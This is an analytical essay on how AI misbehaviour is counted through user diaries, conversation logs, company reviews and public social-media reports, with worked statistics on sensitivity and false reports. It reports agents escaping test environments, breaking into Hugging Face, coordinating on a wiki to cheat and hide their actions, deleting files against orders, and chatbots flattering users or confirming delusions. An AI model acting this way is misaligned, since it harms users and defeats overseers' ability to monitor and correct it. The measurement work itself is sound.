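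Some reported failures have little to do with the AI model. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) analysed 705 failures reported by users of open-source language models and traced the main difficulties to the surrounding software and how people had installed and configured it. Those users ran the models themselves, so the share of failures with such causes would be different for people who open a chatbot in a browser. But chatbot users can also blame the AI for problems it didn't cause. A worker in Hertzum and Hornbæk's study of computer failures made a similar mistake when he logged a missing file and then realised that he had renamed it.

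Other entries describe a system doing what its developer wanted. *MonitrLLM* (2026), which collects students' reports of trouble with ChatGPT, has categories for factual errors, refusals and unresolved dissatisfaction. A refusal may annoy a student and still be correct under the developer's rules. Chen and Hiniker's participants similarly described conflict with their AI companions when safety restrictions interrupted the relationship.

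A response can also please the user while breaking the developer's rules. For example, consider a hypothetical set of 1,000 sessions in which the developer has forbidden flattery.

| | Developer's rules kept | Developer's rules broken |
|---|---|---|
| User objects | 30 (such as a required refusal) | 20 (such as deleting protected files) |
| User is content | 900 | 50 (such as welcome flattery) |

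The same diary can score very differently depending on whose standard defines an incident. Suppose a perfectly attentive diarist records everything he objects to and makes 50 entries. If his own judgement is the standard, the diary's sensitivity and precision are both 100 percent. If the developer's rules are the standard, there were 70 incidents and the diary contains 20 of them, so sensitivity is 29 percent and precision is 40 percent. If a departure from either party's wishes counts, there were 100 incidents and the diary contains half of them.

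### Whose judgement should count

Arzberger and colleagues argue that users are best placed to judge misalignment, because it arises when a response clashes with what matters in a particular situation and is not a property of the model. One participant asked for advice on handling distress among the people she studied. The system suggested that excluding people in the middle of a mental health crisis failed to respect lived experience. She saw an ethical problem in this advice, but a reviewer who knew nothing about research with vulnerable people might have found it thoughtful.

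Studies that compare users with outsiders provide some evidence for this view. *MonitrLLM* reports that the failures students described were not always apparent to coders from the transcripts. Castillo and Hartson's students reported eight difficulties that experts could not find on tape.

Whether a reply is acceptable can also depend on what the user wants. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions of sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter and agree, and found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often looked for affirming replies. A reviewer who marks every such reply as misbehaviour overrides what these users asked for. But if reviewers rely on the developer's rules instead, a developer could permit flattery that keeps customers happy and then truthfully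 report that its system never breaks the rules.

The main objection is that users often don't know what the system did. Some of the blind participants accepted wrong answers about microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which were difficult to check. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. One participant did worse with the more sycophantic chatbot and blamed their own uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternatives only because their questions weren't open-ended enough. Neither participant would have had an incident to log in a diary. Noshin and colleagues found that users detected sycophancy by comparing several systems or testing one for consistency, which takes more effort than most people put into an ordinary conversation.

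Harm can also build up even when a user would not object to any single reply. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. People who talked to a sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real social interactions, yet by the end they were nearly as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. If they had kept an incident diary, they would probably have recorded that they were content.

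In the worst cases, the AI may have affected the user's judgement, which a diary relies on. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports, about half from the people affected and half from others who knew of the case. A belief that the AI was conscious appeared in 17 percent of the first-hand reports and 46 percent of the second-hand ones. Affected people may not mention the belief because they don't see it as a symptom. But the two sets of reports describe different people, and the second-hand cases may have been more severe, since intensive use was about twice as common in them. Outsiders also missed some problems, mentioning compulsive use in only 4 percent of their reports, against 21 percent of the first-hand ones.

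If misbehaviour is strictly whatever the user objects to, a false report is not an incident until someone notices it. This standard would also make it impossible to ask what a diary misses through inattention. If entries doubled because users had become harder to please, the diary would be correct to show twice as much misbehaviour.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the question is whether the user would still accept the response after learning what the system had done. The user whose agent skipped one of 15 files was content until he found the gap. The novices might have objected to the sycophantic chatbot if someone had shown them what it left out. A grieving person who wanted comfort might not mind learning that a reply was flattering. The transcript and files are then the evidence of what happened, and the user judges whether it was acceptable.

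Relying on the user's verdict doesn't work when the AI has already distorted the user's beliefs, or when a rule protects someone else. A user who gets forbidden help with harassing a neighbour will accept the response however much he knows about it. Researchers who want to count such cases have to judge them by the developer's rules and keep that count separate from users' verdicts. Researchers can't tell from a diary entry alone whether a system was scheming or malfunctioning, and this is even harder to tell from public posts, but they can establish what the system did.

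## Conversation logs and the failures users let pass

AI companies keep records of their users' conversations, so researchers can look for misbehaviour without relying on users to report it. In a log analysis, people or AI models read whole transcripts and label what went wrong, even if the user didn't complain. Tang and colleagues' analysis of coding sessions counted only episodes in which the developer objected. Researchers who also count failures that drew no objection can estimate how many users let pass.

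### 100,000 conversations reviewed by AI models

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used AI models to review 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million chats with ChatGPT. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details. The models judged that 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations contained a failure.

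| Kind of failure | Share of failed conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Visible: the user reacted | 12% | 7,500 |
| Invisible: the user did not react | 79% | 49,400 |
| Mixed: the user reacted to some failures but not others | 9% | 5,600 |

In the first stage of the review, a model tagged each conversation with any of about 60 signals, such as the AI showing false confidence or the user repeating a request. In the second, a model used the tags to decide whether there had been a failure, whether the user had reacted, and which of several patterns the failure fitted. Three patterns were by far the most common. In a "walkaway", the conversation stops before the user's problem is solved. In a "silent mismatch", the AI answers a slightly different question from the one the user asked. In a "confidence trap", the user accepts a wrong answer that the AI stated with certainty.

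The figure of 63 percent is far too broad to serve as a rate of misbehaviour, because much of what it counts is error. An AI that misreads a question has made a mistake, but hiding its uncertainty would come closer to misleading the user.

The measured failure rate also depends heavily on how the models were told to label conversations. In an earlier version of the paper, Potts and Sudhof used a more cautious procedure on 168,563 WildChat conversations and found failures in only 18 percent. Walkaways made up 5.9 percent of those failures, but in the later version they were the most common pattern. The share of failures that were invisible only changed from 78 to 79 percent, so it seems less sensitive to the procedure than the number of failures or the ranking of patterns.

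### Agreement between models

Potts and Sudhof measured how often two models gave the same conversation the same label. When the models read only the transcript, average agreement was 86 percent. That average treats each of the four possible labels (no failure, visible, invisible and mixed) as a separate yes-or-no question. If one model answers "invisible" and the other "no failure", they still agree that the conversation is neither visible nor mixed, and so score 50 percent. The share of conversations that got the same label from both models is therefore lower:

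1 − 2 × (1 − 0.86) = 0.72

The table shows this share for all three versions of the test, along with the agreement on walkaways. The last column is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| What the models read | Same failure label | Agreement on walkaways | Kappa for walkaways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags only | 88% | 91% | 0.81 |
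| Transcript only | 72% | 49% | 0.16 |
| Tags and transcript | 82% | 79% | 0.59 |

When the models read only the transcript, they disagreed about half the time on whether a conversation was a walkaway. This is understandable, because their instructions were to look for a missing message from the user, and neither a user who got a usable answer nor one who gave up sends another message. A reviewer can only guess from the last reply which happened, so some of the conversations labelled walkaways probably ended with a satisfied user.

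The tags made the models' labels match more often, but they may not have made the labels more accurate. Two models that start from the same tags will share any mistakes in them. Even models that work separately can miss the same bug or label the same false claim as true. To measure accuracy, researchers need reviewers who know the right answer. For the earlier version, Potts and Sudhof each read 100 transcripts alongside the model's analysis and found its labels to be high quality. But seeing the analysis while reading makes it easier to agree with.

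The models agreed more on what users did than on what the AI did wrong. Kappa was 0.70 for whether the user had corrected the AI, but only 0.49 for factual errors and 0.46 for false confidence. The count of complaints is therefore more reliable than the count of failures, and the share of failures that users let pass depends on both.

### The same requests with newer models

WildChat's conversations are with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. Potts and Sudhof therefore took 2,000 user requests from single-exchange conversations and generated new replies with two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, and two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The original replies failed 41.7 percent of the time, compared with under 10 percent for the newer models. Sonnet never drifted off topic, while the original replies did so 74 times, but it gave users more than they had asked for in 558 cases,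 up from 344 in the original replies.

This improvement is much larger than Potts and Sudhof predicted. In the earlier version, they used a Claude Opus model to analyse 1,044 failed conversations, and it classified 91 percent as involving the way the AI and the user interacted. They estimated that 94 percent of those failures would persist with a more capable model. In the new test, at least three-quarters of failures disappeared, although the test covered only single exchanges.

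Part of the improvement could come from the reviewer, Opus 4.6, which labelled all the replies, including its own, and may miss mistakes that it would also make. Potts and Sudhof argued earlier that their reviewing model was reliable because it was much more capable than the one it was judging, but that argument doesn't apply when the two are equally capable.

Most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible. No user ever saw the new replies, so this finding doesn't show how people react to newer models.

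### Why silence is not the same as failing to notice

A conversation with a single exchange ends with the AI's reply, so the user has no chance to complain in it. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share of failures dropped from 79 to 50 percent. If every failure in a single-exchange conversation counts as invisible, these figures imply that about 58 percent of all failures came from single-exchange conversations, where the record could not have shown a reaction.

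The instructions to the reviewing models define an invisible failure as one that the user "did not catch" or did not react to. The difference between these matters for a diary because a user might notice an invented reference and look up the real one without telling the AI. A log reviewer would see at most a walkaway, but the user could explain in a diary what went wrong.

The log therefore doesn't put a ceiling of 12 percent on a diary's sensitivity. Let *q* be the share of failed conversations in which the user notices at least one failure, and *c* the chance that a user who notices says so in the chat. Users reacted to at least one failure in 21 percent of failed conversations, the visible and mixed groups together, so:

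*q* = 0.21 / *c*

The log does not show *c*, so the next table uses three possible values. For each value, it uses the earlier example's probabilities that a user judges a noticed incident to be misbehaviour (0.80) and records it (0.75).

| Chance that users who notice complain in the chat | Failed conversations where the user notices | Failed conversations that reach the diary |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 21% | 13% |
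| 0.50 | 42% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 50% |

The same log is compatible with either a poor diary or a fairly good one. The 12 percent figure is not a minimum, because someone who gets angry at a chatbot may still not fill in a form. Researchers could estimate *c* by asking a sample of users, soon after a session, what they had noticed but not mentioned.

Users' reactions also depend on the task. In Potts and Sudhof's data, visible failures were most over-represented in software development, where code often fails openly and many users are experts, while silent mismatches were over-represented in creative writing. Programmers would probably keep more complete diaries than novelists, even if both met the same number of failures.

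### Conduct that users approve of

Some users say nothing because they like what the AI did. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used Claude models to review 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation might distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values.

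The most common severe form was a risk to users' beliefs, for example when the AI confirmed a delusion. It appeared in 0.076 percent of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,100. The AI often treated ordinary coincidences as proof that someone was stalking the user, with replies such as "CONFIRMED".

Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average rated conversation. Users who had acted against their own values gave ratings well below average, often because they had come to regret what they did. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then told Claude, "it wasn't me".

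Someone who gives a conversation a thumbs up is unlikely to enter it in an incident diary. A diary would therefore miss many of the cases in which an AI system strengthens a delusion, and reminders to record incidents would not help, because users would not judge these conversations to be incidents. But each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked one part and disliked another. It is also unknown how the same users would have rated a more candid answer.

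A diary could record regret better than a log. A man who sends his former partner an AI-written message and regrets it the next day may never return to the conversation to complain. Sharma and colleagues think they probably undercounted such cases for this reason. But not every regretted message involves misbehaviour, because an AI that writes what a user requested may have done what both the user and the developer wanted.

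*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence that people like being flattered. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version that treated their actions as justified or one that treated them as unjustified. People who talked to the approving version became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again.

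People called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. This is more worrying for a diary, because they were unlikely to log flattery that they took for an impartial opinion. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the work to three experiments with 2,405 people in a later version published in *Science*.

The comparison exaggerates how much people prefer flattery to honest advice. The researchers told the other chatbot to treat each person's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they had done. People may have preferred approval to condemnation, so a balanced adviser might have scored as well as the flatterer. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to watch for flattery, as diary keepers could be asked to do. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may like flattery less once someone points it out, but they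 did not test this.

### What companies found in their own records

Companies also search their records for agents that misbehave. On 26 September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents (Mills, 2026). These included models bypassing guardrails, escaping from test environments and hijacking websites. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies, and some of the attempts had failed.

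The published accounts do not show how many of these incidents arose in ordinary customer use. Mills's sources said the incidents occurred "in internal testing and in the real world", but gave no numbers for either. Even the real-world incidents may not have involved customers, because an agent can break into a real website during a test.

In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July while trying to do better on a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company was evaluating the models in settings unlike those its customers use. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about agents that went too far on their websites. Zahn, in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, reports that this conduct, too, occurred during training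 and testing. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026), in the Reuters report *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, describe agents that leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. The agents had access to the images because OpenAI uses some customer data for training.

Testing alone could produce tens of thousands of incidents. Mills notes that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. In one set of experiments, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs, on tasks it couldn't solve any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts, none involving a customer. That count mostly reflects how many tests a company runs and how hard it provokes the model, so it isn't comparable to the number of entries in users' diaries.

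The accounts also seem to count different things. One Reuters source estimated that OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September, far fewer than Mills's total for the two companies and outside researchers. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in, which could count as one incident or as hundreds. The number also grows when companies look harder. Anthropic, Google and Meta found similar behaviour by their own agents after the Hugging Face case prompted them to search.

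These reviews reveal little about everyday use, but they are good evidence of how much reviewers can miss. Outside researchers found many of OpenAI's incidents, and the company had missed some for months. In one incident, its agents took over a nearly abandoned German wiki, where they exchanged ways to cheat on tasks and hide what they were doing. Part of the difficulty is the amount of data, as OpenAI was reviewing roughly 50 petabytes, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026).

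Reviewers, like diarists, can also notice an incident and misjudge it. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in began. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

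### How good a standard a transcript is

A transcript is the most practical reference standard for an AI incident diary, but it lacks the files an agent worked on and seldom shows what the user already knew or what they did with the answer. Sharma and colleagues could not observe people's values directly, so they mostly measured the potential for harm and counted actual harm only when users said something that revealed it.

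Privacy rules restrict reviewers further. Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time, so they could not follow a person whose dependence on Claude grew over several weeks. A diarist could report that change. The researchers also relied largely on model-written summaries to avoid exposing private conversations, and they found that the summaries did not always match the transcripts.

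Rare incidents are especially hard to count when the reviewer makes mistakes. Suppose that 26 in every 100,000 conversations contain a severe incident, and that a model finds them all but wrongly flags another 50 conversations. The measured rate would be 0.076 percent, the same as Sharma and colleagues' figure, but two-thirds of the flagged conversations would be false alarms.

The published checks on their model don't rule this out. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". That is a lenient test, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases. The first screening step also missed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe problems. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

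Even a very large log may not show a reliable trend. Sharma and colleagues studied changes between late 2024 and late 2025 using more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time. The share with disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. But more vulnerable people may have started to leave ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

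Improvements in other areas could have the same effect. Suppose that users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 20 are disempowering and 500 contain basic mistakes. If a better model reduces the 500 to 200, and users don't rate the 300 conversations that no longer annoy them, 700 ratings remain. The disempowering share rises from 2 to 2.9 percent, although there are still 20 such conversations. Selective reporting can therefore distort a log as well as a diary.

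Companies control most of the logs and decide who may study them. WildChat is open to anyone, but its users agreed to have their conversations published, which may have affected who took part and what they discussed. Anthropic's data come from ordinary customers, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the same conversations. A company investigating itself may also have reasons to look less closely. Two people familiar with OpenAI's investigation told Seetharaman and colleagues that it was tightly restricted and shaped by lawyers. Reuters had earlier reported that the lawyers discouraged investigators from widening their search, which OpenAI denies.

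Covert misbehaviour causes the most serious problem, because the diarist and the reviewer are likely to miss the same incidents. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents and a diary records 288 of them, so its true sensitivity is 0.288. A reviewer finds 700. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the diarist's, about 202 of the diary's 288 incidents will be among the 700, and the measured sensitivity will be 202/700, or about 0.289. But if the reviewer misses only incidents that the diarist also missed, all 288 will be among the 700, and the measured sensitivity will be 0.41.

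False alarms by the reviewer instead lower the apparent sensitivity. If the reviewer also labels 700 acceptable replies as incidents, it drops to 288/1,400, or 0.21. A standard as broad as Potts and Sudhof's could easily have this effect, because it counts many replies that users would not regard as misbehaviour. A second reviewer, human or model, can remove some false alarms but cannot find incidents that left no trace in the transcript. Finding those requires other records, such as logs of the files an agent changed and the websites it contacted.

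## Incidents that users choose to report in public

Users who catch an AI system misbehaving sometimes post the evidence online, and researchers can collect these posts without recruiting anyone or asking an AI company for its logs. The posts can cover any company's products and can describe damage that a transcript leaves out, such as an emptied folder.

Nobody knows how many people encountered an incident and did not post about it. Researchers who recruit a diary panel, however, know who agreed to report and for how long. Neely and Ström, for example, could ask people who had sent no reports why they hadn't.

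The share of incidents that users post can also grow by a much larger factor than the share that diarists record. In the earlier example, users noticed 384 of 1,000 incidents and judged them to be misbehaviour. If diarists already record 75 percent of those, better recording can raise the number of true entries by a third at most. If users post one in 200 of them, about two reach the public, and a shift to one in 100 would double that count even though hardly any users had changed their habits.

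### Older systems that depend on volunteers

Medicine regulators have relied on voluntary reports for decades. Britain's Yellow Card scheme lets patients report their own suspected reactions to medicines. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared such reports with other evidence. In the median study, 94 percent of side effects went unreported. The median was still 85 percent in studies of particular serious reactions.

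Under-reporting ranged from 82 to 98 percent in the middle half of the studies, so correcting a count could mean multiplying it by anything from about 6 to 50.

Publicity can also change the number of reports quickly. In 2007 the maker of a thyroid medicine sold in New Zealand changed the tablets' inactive ingredients and appearance but kept the active ingredient. Faasse, Cundy and Petrie (2009), in *Thyroxine*, write that the regulator had received 14 reports about the medicine in 30 years, then received more than 1,400 in the next 18 months, amid heavy press and television coverage. Some patients may have reacted to the new tablets, but a roughly 2,000-fold rise in the monthly rate of reports is hard to explain without the coverage.

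Most people who volunteer to report incidents don't file any reports, even when they have a tool for it. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, offered a browser extension, RegretsReporter, that let people report YouTube videos they regretted watching. According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), more than 37,000 people installed it, but fewer than one in 20 filed a report. The others may have forgotten about it or had nothing to report. Mozilla knew how many people had the tool, but researchers who search social media for incidents don't know how many users would be willing to post about one.

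### How researchers found 698 incidents on X

The most ambitious collection of public reports about AI comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British research organisation. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for evidence of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of its user or developer, or conceals what it is doing. This broader category is close to misbehaviour as defined here, but it leaves out most flattery.

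The study collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and include either an image or a link to a shared chat.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a first screening by an AI model | 183,420 |
| Posts that a second model scored at 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
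| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The first model was instructed to keep anything doubtful. The second, Claude Opus 4.6, read the text and images and scored how credible the evidence was. To score 5, a post needed a transcript or screenshot more plausibly explained by scheming-related behaviour than by an ordinary error. The second model was instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt, and to mark down jokes, advertising, deliberate attempts to provoke the system and refusals that followed the developer's rules.

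It also had to mark down posts from users who seemed paranoid or who were role-playing about a conscious AI. This removes many unreliable stories but also makes the collection a poor place to look for the confirmed delusions that Sharma and colleagues found in Claude's logs.

One incident can produce many posts. Of the 895 posts, 112 were about an agent that deleted a user's emails while ignoring her orders to stop. Shaffer Shane and colleagues therefore grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. Finally, they reviewed every group of three or more posts, and they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for this step.

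This review corrected some mistakes and probably introduced others. The researchers separated six posts about Claude deleting data after finding that they described six different events. They also split five posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents, but by their own descriptions, two of those posts concern the deletion of a production database, two concern one wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of several agents' failures.

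The database case also seems to predate the study. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) dates what appears to be the same deletion to July 2025, three months before the collection began. Late posts can therefore cause an old incident to be counted in a later month, much as telescoping does in surveys.

### How many of the 698 could be false

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the scoring on 52 posts, some chosen as examples of each kind of behaviour and others chosen because they showed none. Two experts scored every post, and their agreement was 0.70 on a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Nine AI models then scored the same posts. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the experts' combined score, at 0.77.

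That does not show that the model is a better judge than either expert, because the researchers compared it with the average of two people's scores, which is steadier than one person's, and picked it because it came first on these same 52 posts. Clear examples and clear non-examples are also easier to tell apart than the borderline posts that make up most of the real collection. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so raising the threshold by one point would leave 182.

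A more serious difficulty is that genuine reports are rare among the screened posts. The model accepted 895 of 183,420, or 0.49 percent. If it wrongly accepted just 0.3 percent, the false reports would number:

183,420 × 0.003 ≈ 550

Only 345 of the 895 reports, or 39 percent, would then be genuine. The share of genuine incidents could be even lower, because merging duplicates removed 197 posts and a false report is less likely to have duplicates than a well-known true one. If none of the 550 false reports had a duplicate, 148 of the 698 incidents would be real.

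A test on 52 posts cannot rule this out. Even if none of the 52 had shown scheming and the model had rejected them all, it could still wrongly accept up to 5.6 percent of such posts (95 percent confidence). Showing that the rate is below 0.3 percent would take about 1,000 such posts without a mistake. It would be easier to have independent reviewers check a random 100 of the 895 accepted posts, which would directly measure the share that show scheming.

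The estimate of 550 false reports is too high if the model's error rate was constant. In the first month 31,159 posts passed the screening, so an error rate of 0.3 percent would have produced 93 false reports, but the researchers found only 65 incidents. A constant rate could not have been much above 0.21 percent, which would still mean up to about 380 false reports over the five months, more than half of the 698 incidents.

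Reviewers who see only the post cannot settle every case. A user can edit a screenshot or leave out the instruction that caused the behaviour. In one case that looked authentic, a user asked Google's Antigravity coding tool to clear a cache and it deleted everything on a drive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may do such things because it misread an instruction, which would make the case an error rather than misbehaviour.

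### What the fivefold rise could mean

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. False reports cast less doubt on this rise than on the total. If the model wrongly accepted a constant 0.1 percent of screened posts, it would have produced 31 false reports in the first month and 53 in the last. Removing them leaves 34 and 266 genuine incidents, an almost eightfold rise. False reports would have exaggerated the trend only if the model's error rate had gone up.

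Shaffer Shane and colleagues defend the trend by pointing out that incidents grew much faster than talk about scheming or general annoyance with AI. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and posts that mentioned AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Statistical tests also show that chance is a very unlikely explanation for the trend.

These comparisons make it unlikely that a general increase in talk about AI caused the rise. They are less informative about the people who post credible incidents, because more than 99 percent of the screened posts failed the scoring. The 1.7-fold rise mostly reflects jokes, complaints and vague worries. The number of programmers who leave agents running on their own files could have grown fivefold without changing that figure much.

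The public count depends on three quantities:

public incidents = sessions × incidents per session × share of incidents that reach the count

If agents ran 2.45 times as many sessions and users posted twice the share of the incidents they found, the number of public reports would rise by a factor of 2.45 × 2 = 4.9, even if agents misbehaved no more often.

More sessions are very plausibly part of the explanation. OpenClaw, a free program for running personal AI agents, appeared in November 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released models better suited to working alone during the five months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues themselves point to these launches.

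Users may also have posted better evidence. The share of screened posts that scored 5 or more rose from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, which could mean that agents misbehaved more often or that screenshots became more convincing. A coding agent typically displays the commands it runs, so a screenshot of one deleting a folder is stronger evidence than a screenshot of a chatbot's odd remark. A shift from chatbots to agents would therefore raise the scores even if both had always misbehaved at the same rate.

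Attention to famous cases could also have contributed. In February 2026 a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected an agent's code, and the agent then published a blog post shaming him. The researchers merged six posts about this case into one incident. Merging removes repeated accounts of a famous case, but it doesn't remove separate incidents that other users post because that case made theirs seem worth sharing.

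Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that their method cannot reliably track how inclined models are to scheme, and that wider use of agents or changes in reporting could explain the increase. The evidence supports a real rise in well-documented public reports, and probably in the number of incidents people encounter, but it does not show that the rate per session rose fivefold.

### The near-doubling in July 2026

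CLTR now runs the search continuously as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the British government's AI Security Institute. The observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). News outlets led with the near-doubling, which The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) described as a "record pace".

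Most of July's increase was a return to the level of the spring. The Observatory recorded an earlier peak of 10.5 incidents a day in March, then averaged 5.3 a day in June and 9.9 in July. The new record is 11.3 a day, from 338 incidents in the 30 days to 7 August. If the March peak also covered 30 days, it represents about 315 incidents, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of 23.

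Reports fell between March and June, though nothing suggests that people halved their use of agents that spring. Developers may have improved their systems, users may have tired of posting, or the search may have caught less. If July's rise is evidence that the agents' conduct worsened, the earlier fall is equally evidence that it improved.

Publicity may have encouraged people to post in July. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, and IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), published on 6 August, describes several cases that came to light in the previous few weeks in which models acted against real systems without authorisation. The timing fits, but no one has shown that these stories prompted the extra reports. One test would be to check how long after each incident users posted the reports that appeared in July. If publicity had prompted people to report older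 incidents, that delay should have grown.

*Число сообщений о «взбесившихся ИИ-агентах» почти удвоилось за месяц* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports the Observatory's caution that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools, how active users are and how willing they are to report problems. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* adds that software developers posted most of this year's cases and that most of the cases caused no significant harm. The Observatory also classified a growing share of cases as more severe. This could be because AI systems behaved worse, or because users became more willing to post dramatic cases after a month of dramatic news.

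Publishing one incident count can also add entries to another. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically labels news articles about AI. One entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026), classifies a news story about the July figures as an AI incident in its own right. The entry's machine-written explanation lists "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms, although the Observatory had stressed that most of its cases did little damage.

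*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. The researchers coded each case by hand, which should remove some mistakes, but they could not code incidents that the news never covered. They list selective reporting of incidents as a limitation.

### Other collections, other proportions

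The kinds of incident in a collection depend heavily on where its authors look. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild gathers complaints about AI agents. Its page *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 of them, mostly from places where programmers discuss their tools, such as GitHub, where users file bug reports, and the forums Hacker News and LessWrong. An AI model sorted the reports into 14 categories and rated the harm in each report.

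The model rated 40.7 percent of the reports as negligible, 38.1 percent as minor (the user could recover what was lost) and 3.4 percent as severe. Overeagerness is the largest named category, at 43.4 percent. Reward hacking, in which a system satisfies a test or measure without doing the intended job, accounts for 6.0 percent. The site describes its contents as "Reports, not verified events".

A bug report may be the best way to get a small annoyance fixed, while people posting on X compete for an audience. GitHub may therefore attract duller incidents than X, even when both come from the same users. Neither mix of incidents shows what happens in ordinary use. Mittal and colleagues also found that Reddit frequencies hardly matched users' experience, which is another reason for caution.

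Journalists have little reason to cover minor incidents such as a deleted folder, so collections built on news coverage miss most of what users post. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a long-running archive of harm from all kinds of AI, added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. The Observatory found more than twice as many on X in July alone, although it looks for a much narrower range of conduct.

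Kumar and colleagues show most clearly how disclosure affects incident counts. Their registry holds 487 records of events involving AI agents, from 17 kinds of source. They marked each record by whether anyone had suffered a real consequence.

| How the event came to light | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
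| Researcher reported a weakness to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 336 records in which an agent based on generative AI took the action itself, 81 (24 percent) involved real harm. This share depends on which incidents people publish, so it does not measure the chance that a failing agent hurts someone. If security researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share would drop to 19 percent with no change in how any agent behaves. Excluding the registry's largest source, a security blog, raises it to 31 percent, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40 percent.

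The same problem can create a false pattern. Real harm appears in 54 percent of these records for fully autonomous agents and in 8 percent for agents that need approval before acting. Approval may well prevent harm, but this difference cannot establish that, because only two of the records for agents that need approval describe an attack in real use or a failure without an attacker, compared with 33 for autonomous agents. The rest of the approval records came from researchers looking for weaknesses, who seldom cause harm.

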